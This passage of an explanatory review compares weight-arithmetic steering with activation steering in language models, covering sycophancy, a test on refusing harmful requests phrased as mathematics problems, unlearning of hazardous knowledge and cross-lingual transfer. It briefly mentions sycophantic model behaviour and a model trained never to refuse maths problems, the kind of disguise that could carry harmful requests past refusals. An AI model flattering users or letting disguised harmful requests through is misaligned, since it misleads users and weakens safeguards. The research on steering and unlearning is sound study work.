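where θ is the original set of weights and k is the strength. This method often changed behaviour further from the training examples than activation steering did before general capabilities declined. On sycophancy, according to the announcement of *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, it was better at changing the content of answers and not only their tone. In another test, the researchers trained a model never to refuse mathematics problems, then tried to make it refuse harmful requests written like mathematics problems. Weight steering worked, but activation steering with the same refusal examples did not.

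The main comparison was against persona vectors, so it does not show that weight steering beats the best activation methods. The tests for side effects were narrow multiple-choice questions, the kind that missed much of the damage in Raj's study. In a reader's rough replication, posted below the announcement, weight steering beat an engineered prompt on a measure of changing the target value without changing others, but eight activation methods scored higher than weight steering.

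Selective forgetting is a harder test for a fixed vector, which has to suppress one body of knowledge and spare the rest. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), raising the coefficient of a vector that improved truthfulness scores either left scores on hazardous knowledge and on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, unchanged or lowered both. Methods that used the concept vector to train the weights did achieve selective forgetting. The test was unfavourable to steering because the vector represented truthfulness, not the hazardous subjects.

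The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that steering is limited mainly by adding a fixed vector, rather than by working on activations. They trained methods in English and measured how much of the improvement carried over to prompts in four other languages. On the smaller Gemma model, the difference of means kept 46% of its improvement, while LoRA kept 92%. An activation method that learns a different strength for each token and acts at every layer also kept 92%, and its single-layer version kept 82%. The choice of vector also matters, since ReFT-r1, which adds a fixed vector trained on the output, kept 66%. FLAS, another activation method that adapts to the input, kept only 43%, so adapting to the input does not by itself make steering transfer.
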